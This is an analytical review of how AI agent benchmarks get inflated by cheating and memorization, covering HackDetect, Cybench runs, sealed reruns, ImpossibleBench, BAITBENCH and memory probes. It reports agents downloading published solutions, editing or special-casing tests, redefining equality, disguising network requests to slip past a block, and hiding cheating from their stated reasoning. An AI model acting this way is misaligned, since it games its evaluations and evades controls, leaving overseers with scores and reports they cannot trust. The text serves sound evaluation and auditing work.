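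In one task from AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks, the agent had to write a fast version of a database operation called a hash join. A test folder contained the expected number of matches and a checksum of the result, and a program that just returned them would have run almost instantly. The agent wrote a real hash join and never opened the folder. CAISI found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at commits from after the task's date but never at the fix for the issue it was working on.

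This standard works well for labels and checksums, since an auditor can check whether those values appear in the submission. It is harder to apply to ideas. An agent that reads the published fix and then writes its own version may have learned what the bug was and which file to change, which is often most of the work, but its patch could still look quite different from the reference patch. When the record shows that an agent read the full solution before its first correct edit, it seems safer to treat the credit as doubtful than to clear the run because the wording differs.

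### How often the method is right

Shao and colleagues also compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 runs from Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks. The main shortcut on these tasks is to find the paper behind a question and copy its solution. People classed 38 of the runs as copying, and HackDetect caught 29 of them. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs that people classed as genuine derivation. In the remaining 3, the model answered from memory without using tools. HackDetect flagged none of these, and Shao and colleagues treated them as out of scope.

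So 29 of its 31 flags were right, a precision of 0.94, and it found 76% of the copying. The precision is higher than it would be on most benchmarks because nearly three quarters of these runs were copies. If only 5 runs in 100 were copies, HackDetect, with the same error rates, would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 95, so only one flag in five would be right. Twelve derivations are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but an auditor should not expect a precision of 0.94 on a benchmark where copying is rare.

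GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 together passed 494 of their 960 attempts on the full Frontier Science set. HackDetect flagged 331 of those passes (67.0%), with similar rates for GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi-k2.6 (69.7%). In the hand-labelled set, HackDetect missed copying more often than it flagged copying that hadn't happened, so the true share may be higher. One reason for caution is that the default judge, GPT-5.5, also produced more than half of the passing runs.

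Shao and colleagues estimated how much copying raised scores, which run from 0 to 1, by comparing runs in a hand-labelled subset. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The difference of 0.447 is between two groups of existing runs, although they report it as the gap against runs of the same tasks without the source and describe it as the effect of removing access to the answer. A good derivation will also tend to resemble the paper and score well, so some of the gap would probably exist even if no agent had copied anything. The 0.447 is therefore better evidence that copying raises scores than of how much it raises them.

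They report larger gaps for four other cases, up to 1.00 for the empty book summary. These are individual failures, so they show how wrong a score can be but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Which of the rates describe a benchmark

HackDetect's audit covered 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, but the percentages do not all measure the same thing.

| Benchmark | Audited | Positive | What was audited |
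|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Every passing run by two models |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One record per task; a positive means an available shortcut, used or not |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 (9.4%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
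| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 (5.7%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | Runs not preselected |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | Runs not preselected |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | Runs not preselected |

The remaining sets had almost no positives: 3 in 300 runs on an internal browsing test, and none at all in five others.

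In the third row, closer examination confirmed cheating in about a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified runs that already looked suspicious, so the figure is not the rate of cheating across all runs. Across the five preselected sets, only 55 of 478 runs were confirmed. Even if the examination missed some cases, this is a strong reason not to report suspicious events as confirmed cases.

AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks that need repair, and it shouldn't be quoted as a rate of cheating. The paper's summary presents the figure as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but its detailed AutoLab audit counts a task as positive if a shortcut was available, even if the agent didn't use it. The 24 positive tasks include the hash join, where the agent ignored the stored answer. In another, the agent had to sort 50 million numbers quickly, and the test used the same numbers in every timed trial.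 A program could have saved the sorted result and returned it, but the agent wrote a real sorting program.

### A published answer with no lookup

Shao and colleagues illustrate their whole procedure with one AutoLab case, the one where their diagnosis is least secure. The task was to find a sorting network that sorts any 16 values with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two values if they are out of order. The task description identifies a known network with 60 comparisons, available in published sources. The agent submitted that network and received full credit.

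HackDetect finds all three links here. The answer was public, the agent reproduced it, and the grader rewarded it as if the agent had searched for a network itself. The evidence that the agent used the public answer is that its submission matches the published construction and the log contains no computation that could have discovered it independently.

Neither fact shows where the agent got the 60 comparisons. The case description mentions no web page that the agent opened and no file from which it read the list. Shao and colleagues define active use of a shortcut as reading, searching or adapting to feedback, and they point to none of these here. A model that had memorized the network in training could have written it out and left the same record. A model is also likely to have seen a well-known construction many times.

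Recall therefore explains the case at least as well as retrieval does, and better unless the full log or the task description turns out to contain the list of comparisons. Shao and colleagues file the case under "answer source", a category for public answers that also covers a problem with a famous best solution. The category is reasonable for their purpose, since the score is misleading whether the answer was recalled or retrieved, but it doesn't identify the cause. It also fits poorly with the Frontier Science comparison, where they treat answers recalled without tools as out of scope.

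They recommend hiding the known optimum and testing on a new, unpublished instance. A new instance would address both causes, but hiding the optimum would not help if the model has already memorized it. To identify the cause, an auditor could search the complete log for the list of comparisons and, if it isn't there, use a memory probe.

### Searching for solutions on Cybench

Kouremetis and colleagues read run records on a larger scale. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. The agents had a command line and web search. The researchers excluded 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything.

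A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first read every record. It tended to miss things in logs of more than 100 messages, so the team added a program that searched for telltale patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web query. The model then reconsidered every case that only the program had flagged, and a person decided the remaining cases. This approach is sensible, but the team didn't measure the model's accuracy as a judge beforehand, so their results lack an error rate like HackDetect's.

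With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts, or 26.1% counting only passes with no sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried it at least once. Nearly all of the cheating was web search. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages taking a program apart, noted that the task was a known competition puzzle, and downloaded the organizers' solutions, where one of the files contained the flag.

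Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but their method can't support that claim. They count a forbidden search as cheating even if it returns nothing, and they remove the pass whether or not the agent needed what it found. In HackDetect's terms, they require an attempt and a pass, but no link between the two. The 26.1% includes only passes free of suspicion, so the models' real ability was probably higher.

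Their experiment with instructions supports this. The "standard" instruction told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The "severe" instruction listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Passes without cheating | Cheated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 78 |
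| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 30 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 11 |

Under the standard instruction, cheating fell by almost half, but the overall pass rate did not fall. Many models apparently looked up answers they could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles with no instruction, only 8 of them cleanly. Under the standard instruction it passed 20, all cleanly. If the clean rate under the severe instruction is a fair measure of ability, the original score was about 7 points too high, less than half of the 15-point gap. That estimate is also rough, because the team ran each model only once per puzzle under each instruction, and chance could shift a model's result by about four puzzles.

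The individual puzzles differ in the same way. Five had no clean passes without instructions. Under the severe instruction, agents solved two of those five cleanly, one 4 times and the other 5 times. On the other three, agents had only one clean pass under either instruction, compared with 20 cheated passes without instructions. For those three, the published solutions probably did supply ability that the models lacked.

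Eight models still had cheated passes under the severe instruction not to cheat. Attempts that involved web search fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to find the flag on the agent's own machine rose from 15 to 20, and seven models tried this only after the severe instruction. Kouremetis (2026), in a shorter post also titled *Every Model Cheats*, says that the instructions backfired for four models, but the full paper finds that these increases are no larger than chance would produce.

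### Why earlier audits found so little

Earlier audits of Cybench had found little cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported that agents solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's logs. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, a study published in April 2026 by Stein, Brown and others found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. These two figures are not directly comparable with each other or with 37.1%.

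| Audit | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Success because of a looked-up answer | All logs | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and others | Success using a published solution or overwritten tests | 464 passing runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | A pass with any attempt to find the answer | 210 passing runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | The same passes | All 506 runs without instructions | 15.4% |
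| Kouremetis and colleagues | Any attempt, passed or failed | All 506 runs without instructions | 33.0% |

Changing the denominator explains only part of the difference, since 15.4% of all runs is still about fifty times CAISI's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues say they found more partly because they also counted failed attempts. That explains the 33.0% but not the 37.1%, which covers only passing runs. Their looser standard of proof does matter for those runs, because they counted a search based on its wording, while the April study required a confirmed download of a solution.

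The agents and their tools had changed as well. CAISI found four successful lookups in old logs that it had collected for other purposes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by the other models, many of which were older or weaker. CAISI's agents reached the web through general-purpose tools such as the command line, while Dreadnode's had a dedicated search tool and no instruction against using it. All but a few of Dreadnode's models were also newer. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may also have included default instructions that discouraged cheating. Nobody has separated these explanations by running the same models under both sets of conditions.

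CAISI presented its 0.3% as a lower bound and warned that its tool could miss cases. It also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. The figure was a reasonable measure of proven successes among the models of the time, and it misled only people who took it as an estimate of how often agents try to cheat.

### What a run record cannot settle

A run record with no lookup does not show that the agent derived its answer, because the agent could have recalled it without a tool call. In the Frontier Science sample, people could identify three cases of recall because those runs used no tools at all. If the agents had also opened a few relevant files, people might have mistaken the same answers for derivations.

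An agent that writes a near copy of the reference patch may have recalled it from training or retrieved it during the task, so the auditor checks the order of events. If a page or command returned the fix before the agent wrote it, the auditor can say that the agent retrieved the answer, even if the model might already have known it. Without such an event, the auditor can't tell from the match alone whether the agent recalled the fix or retrieved it.

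A model can also use something it remembers from training to look up an answer. The Qwen Team describes a run in which the agent asks itself "what was PR 8486?" and searches the repository's history for that pull request. If the number appears nowhere in the task, the model remembered where the answer was and used its tools to fetch it. The agent still got the answer by retrieving it during the run, but the run also contains evidence of training contamination, so blocking web access or cleaning the history might not fully solve the problem.

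Gaps in a log can also hide where an answer came from. CAISI found that o3 had installed the newest version of a software library and then read the repaired code from the installed copy. If the log had kept only the installation command, this would have looked like routine setup. HackDetect lowers its confidence when code is missing or the log cuts off a tool's output, and an auditor reading by hand should do the same.

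An agent's stated reasoning can reveal cheating, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that a run was honest. Under Dreadnode's severe instruction, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution, noted that it should not read it, and fetched it about 80 messages later after failing to solve the puzzle. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on similar puzzles, and all of them attempted to cheat. CyberScoop reports that the institute also found that the models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. An auditor should therefore rely on commands, outputs and edits, and never clear a run because its reasoning looks honest.

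A complete record shows what the agent did, but not what it would have done without the answer. In a Dreadnode run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a web server's access rules before it searched for a published solution. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't have solved the puzzle alone. After that much failure they may be right, but Claude Opus 4.8 looked up many answers that it turned out not to need, and someone reading its logs might have concluded that it needed them. The automated auditor that Jain used on SWE-bench Pro has the same limit, since it also works only from the record.

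## Removing access to the answer and running again

Jain's auditor could show that a model had copied a fix, but not whether the model needed to. Jain tested that by running the benchmark again with the published fixes out of reach. In a sealed run like this, everything else has to stay the same, including the model, its effort setting, the tasks, the instructions, the tools, the time limit and the grader. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell which change affected the score.

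### Closing off the history and the web

Coding agents mostly find published fixes in the repository's history or on the web, and the Cursor team removed access to both. Before each run, they deleted the repository's Git folder and made a new one with a single commit. They restored the original history for scoring so the tests ran as usual. They also blocked all network traffic except requests to approved package registries, the public services programmers use to install software libraries.

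Dan and colleagues use a stricter method on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which they call the locked protocol. They remove the fix from the repository's history and, while the agent works, let its container connect only to the model's address. Some agents also have web tools that run outside the container, where this block has no effect, so the team switches those off separately. The network is open during setup and grading because 32 tasks download software as part of their tests. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's address, and the block still stopped it.

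Both designs have a weakness. Agents under the locked protocol can't download anything, and some forged the libraries they needed, which is one reason the protocol regrades every patch in a clean container. Cursor's approved registries let agents install real libraries, but an agent might also be able to install a later release of the project it is repairing, which would already contain the fix. CAISI caught o3 reading a fix from an installed package in this way. Jain calls the network block a "best-effort control", so the sealed scores may still include some retrieved answers.

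Blocking only the commands agents are known to use is even weaker. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents tried other commands after the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions.

### Cursor's results

The auditor in Cursor's study was an AI agent. It read the task description and the full record of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max, Anthropic's model at its highest effort setting, and judged whether each run had retrieved the known fix. It did not see which runs had passed, which was a good precaution because knowing that the agent solved a hard task may make an auditor quicker to suspect copying. It judged that 63% of the passing runs had retrieved the fix. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor agreed with a human reader, so the error in that figure is unknown.

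The model found the merged pull request or the repaired file online in 57% of runs and took the fix from the repository's history in 9%. Jain describes these as shares of all runs, but they fit the 63% better as shares of passing runs, with a few runs using both routes. The fix was still in the history partly because Cursor had old copies of the task environments. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits, so a team with newer copies should find less copying from the history.

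Sometimes the environment prompts the agent to search for the answer. In one run, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program, and tried to reproduce it with the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

Jain compared open and sealed scores on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages.

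| Model | Benchmark | Open | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | | | Under 1 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | Multilingual | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
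| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Sealing can reverse a ranking. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was about 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 Max in the open runs but more than 4 points behind in the sealed runs.

Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers. It reported the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro for its own model, which is a reason to trust the result. But Cursor also argues in the same post for benchmarks built from private code, and it has its own, CursorBench, so a finding that public benchmarks are unreliable partly serves its interests.

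### Using the fix and depending on it

Closing off the source of 63% of the passes lowered Opus 4.8's score by only 14 points. Converting the percentages into task counts shows how both figures can be true. The counts below are approximate and assume that the 731 audited runs produced the open score.

| Quantity | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the open run | 87.1% of 731 | 637 |
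| Passes that retrieved the fix | 63% of 637 | 401 |
| Passes that did not | 637 − 401 | 236 |
| Passes in the sealed run | 73.0% of 731 | 534 |
| Fall in passes | 637 − 534 | 103 |
| Retrieved passes solved again | 401 − 103 | 298 |

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes (401 of 637). If all 103 lost passes were among those, it solved about 298 of the 401 tasks (74%) again without access to the fix, and only about 16% of its original score depended on retrieval.

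The figure of 298 also assumes that no task went from failing to passing. If 15 tasks did, the model must have lost 118 earlier passes to end up with 103 fewer, and it solved only 283 of the retrieved tasks again. If some of the losses were among the 236 other passes, the number solved again was higher. Tasks normally change in both directions. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. An auditor who has the grades for both runs should count these changes task by task, since the two totals give only the net change.

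The 63% describes how the model got its credit. An auditor needs it to decide which run records show real problem-solving, for instance before anyone uses them to train another model. The 16% is an estimate of how much of the score would disappear without access to the fix, so it is the figure to use when correcting the score.

Confusing the two leads to large errors. Counting every retrieved pass as a failure would give the model a score of 32% (236 of 731), although it scored 73% when it couldn't access the fixes. From the drop in score alone, one might conclude that the model had copied about a sixth of its passes, but the auditor found copying in nearly two thirds.

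In a study by Dan and colleagues, an unnamed frontier model copied the reference patch word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%) and failed the other 114. This is better evidence than the estimate from Cursor's totals because the tasks are the same in both conditions. The two shares are reasonably close.

Neither result shows that the model worked out the repeated solutions. It may have recalled some or all of the 237, and the same is true of Cursor's 298. The fixes were public before the evaluated models came out, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops retrieval during the test but not memorization during training. The best result under the locked protocol, Opus 5's 99.4% on the 642 tasks, may also include recalled solutions.

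### Other reasons for the score to change

Blocking an agent's access to the answer can break tools it needs for legitimate work. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran several coding agents without web access and found that the search tools in one of them, OpenCode, need to download a program the first time they run. The tools don't work offline unless the program is already installed, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. Otherwise, OpenCode's score without web access might have dropped for a reason unrelated to looking up answers.

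An auditor can check whether the seal broke any tasks by looking at those the agent passed in the open run without retrieving anything. The agent should pass these about as often in the sealed run as in an ordinary repeat of the open run. If it passes them less often, the seal has probably broken something. Jain doesn't report what happened to the 236 such passes by Opus 4.8. The results for Opus 4.6 are reassuring, though, because a seal that broke many tasks should have lowered that model's score too.

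Agents may also waste time in a sealed run looking for an answer that isn't there. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran a range of models on unseen tasks in a sealed container, and most still searched for the published fix, mainly on the harder tasks. An agent that uses up its time this way may fail a task it could have solved, which would make the sealed score too low.

Strict tests can have the same effect. Engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI found serious defects in 249 of the 731 tasks (34.1%). One of the main problems was tests that require details missing from the instructions. Such tests favour agents that copy the reference patch. Some of the 103 passes that Opus 4.8 lost may therefore be cases where the tests rejected correct work. An auditor can find these cases by reading the patches that failed in the sealed run, or avoid most of them by comparing open and sealed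 runs on repaired tasks.

Chance is most likely to explain the small drops. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the lowest and highest scores from ten repeats of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. They also calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks detects a real difference of about 5 points only four times in five. Drops of 14 and 21 points on 731 tasks are much too large to be chance. The smallest drops in Jain's table, such as 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 Max and 1.1 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, could easily be chance when considered on their own.

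But scores fell for all 18 model settings in that table, and chance would have produced some rises. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it removed only the later Git history. It ran eight models on the same 300 Multilingual tasks, once before the change and once after, and none scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-programming tasks, four of the five agents retrieved the original project's code when they had web access, and all four scored higher than in their sealed runs. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the seal, which would also lower every score.

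The size of the drop also varies with the set-up. On Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench* when only the history was removed, but at most 5.1 in Cursor's study, where the web was blocked too. If only the restrictions mattered, the stricter ones should have caused a larger drop. The difference could come from the agent software, the instructions, the task environments or chance.

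Instructions change how often agents search in the open run. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the team told the model to keep working without stopping. Opus 4.8 almost never searched for the fix in Gui's runs, but it retrieved most of its passing answers in Cursor's. The two sets of runs differed in so many ways that it's hard to say why.

Other open runs vary just as much. Dan and colleagues found that Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's repository in 25 of them. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of them. An auditor therefore can't subtract the drop measured for one model, or for one set of instructions, from another score.

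### What a small drop rules out

Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each benchmark. Unless several errors cancelled out, its open scores in Cursor's set-up did not depend much on the web or the repository's history. So if those scores are too high, retrieval can't be the main reason.

The small drop for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it didn't look up the published fixes, because a model that looked up only fixes it could have written itself would also show no drop. Its run records would show how often it looked, but Jain reports the audit only for Opus 4.8 Max. On Multilingual, the drop grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 Max to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. This is evidence that newer models in the series depend more on retrieved fixes, but it doesn't fully support Jain's claim that newer models retrieve them far more often.

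Other tests give little reason to think that Opus 4.6 avoids shortcuts in general. MIRI cites a report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Opus 4.6 tried some form of reward hacking in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test. In another evaluation, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

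A small drop is also compatible with recall and lenient grading, because neither depends on access to the fix.

### Tests designed to separate the causes

A sealed run removes one source of credit from an existing test. Researchers can also design a new test so that honest work and a shortcut lead to different scores. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

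The developers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected result. For example, in a task to write a function that counts certain integers, the right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added another that requires a different result for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they kept an altered test only if both the reference patch and an empty patch failed it.

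The agent can read and edit the tests, and it can submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests failed. Its instructions are to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflict. It can pass only by breaking these instructions. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized the test's input. A few tricks were more elaborate, such as redefining equality in the program so that every comparison succeeds, or counting how often the test calls a function and changing the answer on a later call.

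GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Neither training contamination nor retrieval of the published fix can explain these passes, because a model that reproduced the reference patch would fail. A few passes may come from faulty alterations that the checks missed, but these are unlikely to account for rates this high. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

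The 76% is better understood as how often GPT-5 takes a shortcut when it can see the tests and honest work can't pass them, not as a measure of how much its ordinary SWE-bench score overstates its ability. On the ordinary tasks, an honest solution can pass, and the agent can't see the tests that decide its grade. When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests, the pass rate on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but a similar change on the SWE-bench version only cut it from 66% to 54%.

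Because almost every pass is known to be a shortcut, the benchmark can also measure how well a language model spots cheating in run records. The models its developers tried detected 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. These rates don't transfer directly to Cursor's auditor, because a copied fix may be easier to notice than a subtle special case, but they suggest that a model reading long coding records can miss many cases.

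*BAITBENCH* leaves an honest route open in two of its three tasks and offers a shortcut beside it. The data are newly generated random numbers, so no model can have seen them in training. In one task, the agent has to predict a value *y* for each row of a table from 50 measurements. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value follows the formula

*y* = **β**·**x** + *b* + noise

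Here **x** is the list of measurements, **β** is a set of weights that apply to every row, and *b* is an offset specific to each entity and unrelated to the measurements. The intended solution is to learn **β**. But the same entities appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can also average an entity's known values, which captures *b* and greatly improves the public score. A held-out test that the agent never sees contains only new entities, so the memorized offsets are useless and only **β** helps.

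In the second task, near-copies of the public test rows are hidden in the training data. In the third, the labels are set by coin flip, so an agent that consistently scores further above 50% than chance would explain must have fitted its answers to the public labels.

Comparing the public and held-out scores is a little like comparing an open run with a sealed one, but with an advantage: both scores come from the same submitted program, so the agent's behaviour can't vary between them. The median gap in prediction error on the first two tasks was 1.005 for submissions judged to be reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. However, the judges had seen the held-out scores, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

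The developers ran each of seven agents on 180 task variants, and two language models classed 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. In half of the runs, the instructions included a warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, which lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

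The 57.1% isn't a reliable measure of deliberate cheating. Averaging past values for a known customer is a sensible method if the finished program will serve the same customers, and without the warning the agents had little reason to expect new ones. The judges could also count a program with clean code if its performance collapsed on the held-out data. The 54.0% is more troubling because those agents had been warned. Most agents also seem to have known what they were doing. Among submissions both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents recognized the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of cases.

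Claude Opus 4.6, whose score barely moved in Cursor's sealed runs, had the highest rate of the seven, at 76.1%.

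## Testing whether the model already knew the answer

Even without web access, an agent can draw on what its model learned in training, and nobody can remove that from a finished model. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the benchmark's fixes in the data and once without, and compare the scores. For a large commercial model this is far too expensive, and only the developer could do it. Auditors therefore have to infer memorization from what the model writes. With most of their methods, a result that suggests memorization could also mean that the model knows its subject well.

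### Asking the model for the fix

A memory probe asks a model about a task without giving it the means to solve it. For example, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in the benchmark over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and hidden tests, and it could change its approach after each turn, such as by rewording the request or writing the first words of the other model's reply.

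After every turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information the tested model's reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answer when it asked the questions and could reveal it, so a second judge checked each strong case for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. OpenAI doesn't report how often either judge was wrong.

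Gemini's is the most convincing of the three published examples. Given little more than the identifier of a Django task, Gemini produced the right file, the corrected text-matching rule for usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence from the issue, and wrote the two new lines of the reference patch word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before a step that looks for the username under another field name, while the reference patch puts them after it. With GPT-5.2's order, a site whose users log in with an email address could lock them all out. An agent that submitted GPT-5.2's version might well have failed the tests.

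Claude Opus 4.5 exactly quoted a comment and four lines of astropy code that the reference patch deletes. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, and an agent working on the task would see them as soon as it opened the file. GPT-5's question also included what the change was meant to stop. The quotation shows that the model had memorized some of astropy's old source code, but not that it had memorized the fix.

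None of this supports an estimate of how much of the benchmark is contaminated. OpenAI selected these examples from its strongest cases and doesn't say how many tasks had evidence that strong. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a questioner who has the answer and 15 turns will get more out of a model than someone who asks one neutral question.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models recall SWE-bench Verified tasks. People split each issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and revealed them to the model one round at a time. After each round, they checked the reply for details that matched the hidden reference information but that the model hadn't been given. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and produced parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

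The 65% includes cases where the model only named the affected file or function, which it can often do without remembering the fix. The 18% is harder to explain without memory, although a model might guess a short fix after seeing enough of the issue. Running the same probe on tasks the model could not have seen in training would show how often it succeeds by guessing, but Chen and colleagues describe no such control.

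### Naming the file without seeing the code

Missing-context tests withhold information that the task seems to require and check whether the model succeeds anyway. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked them to name a file that the fix changes.

| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Accuracy across models |
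|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | Below 53% |

OpenAI's o3 had the top score for identifying the file to fix, at 76%. The issue text explains part of that score, since 27% of the Verified issues contain a file path or an import statement that reveals the location. Liang and colleagues removed those issues and found the same ordering. But an issue can point to a file without containing its path. For example, someone who knows Django could guess that a bug in UsernameValidator belongs in the validators file of the login module without having seen the fix.

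The comparison within the same projects is more informative about memory of particular tasks. Accuracy fell by about 8 to 10 points between the Verified tasks and the newer issues. Some of that drop may be due to OpenAI's screening, which removed vague issues from the Verified set. The gap could also understate the effect of memory, because most of the newer issues date from after SWE-bench was assembled but before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen those fixes too.

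The larger drop, on the other projects, suggests that models know the layout of the 12 SWE-bench projects unusually well. Liang and colleagues also call this memorization. An experienced Django programmer has the same real advantage. It makes the score misleading mainly for people who want to know how the agent will do on unfamiliar code.

The second test gives better evidence that models remember specific code. Models received the issue and the file without the functions that the fix changes, and had to rewrite those functions. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the output that matched the real code (a token is a word or part of a word). The best result was 34.9% on Verified tasks but only 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, about the same as on outside projects. General familiarity with a project can't easily explain that difference, but memory of the source code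 from before the fix might, because a fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged.

In a third test, models saw the code just before each change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. The test had no comparison set, and some of the passages may be single lines that any good programmer would write.

### The threefold and sixfold gaps

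Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the models' results on SWE-bench Verified with their results on 500 issues from BeetleBox, a data set of bugs from other projects, and on two monthly sets from SWE-rebench. In one version the models saw only the issue, and in the other they also saw a list of the project's files. Each cell gives the result for Claude 3.5 first.

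| What the model saw and had to name | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only; every changed file | 65.0% / 63.2% | 12.2% / 12.0% | 17.4% / 19.3% | 12.0% / 8.0% |
| Issue only; at least one | 72.8% / 71.0% | 43.0% / 44.6% | 34.9% / 38.5% | 34.0% / 30.0% |
| Issue and file list; every changed file | 76.0% / 73.0% | 21.0% / 17.6% | 43.1% / 44.0% | 28.0% / 22.0% |
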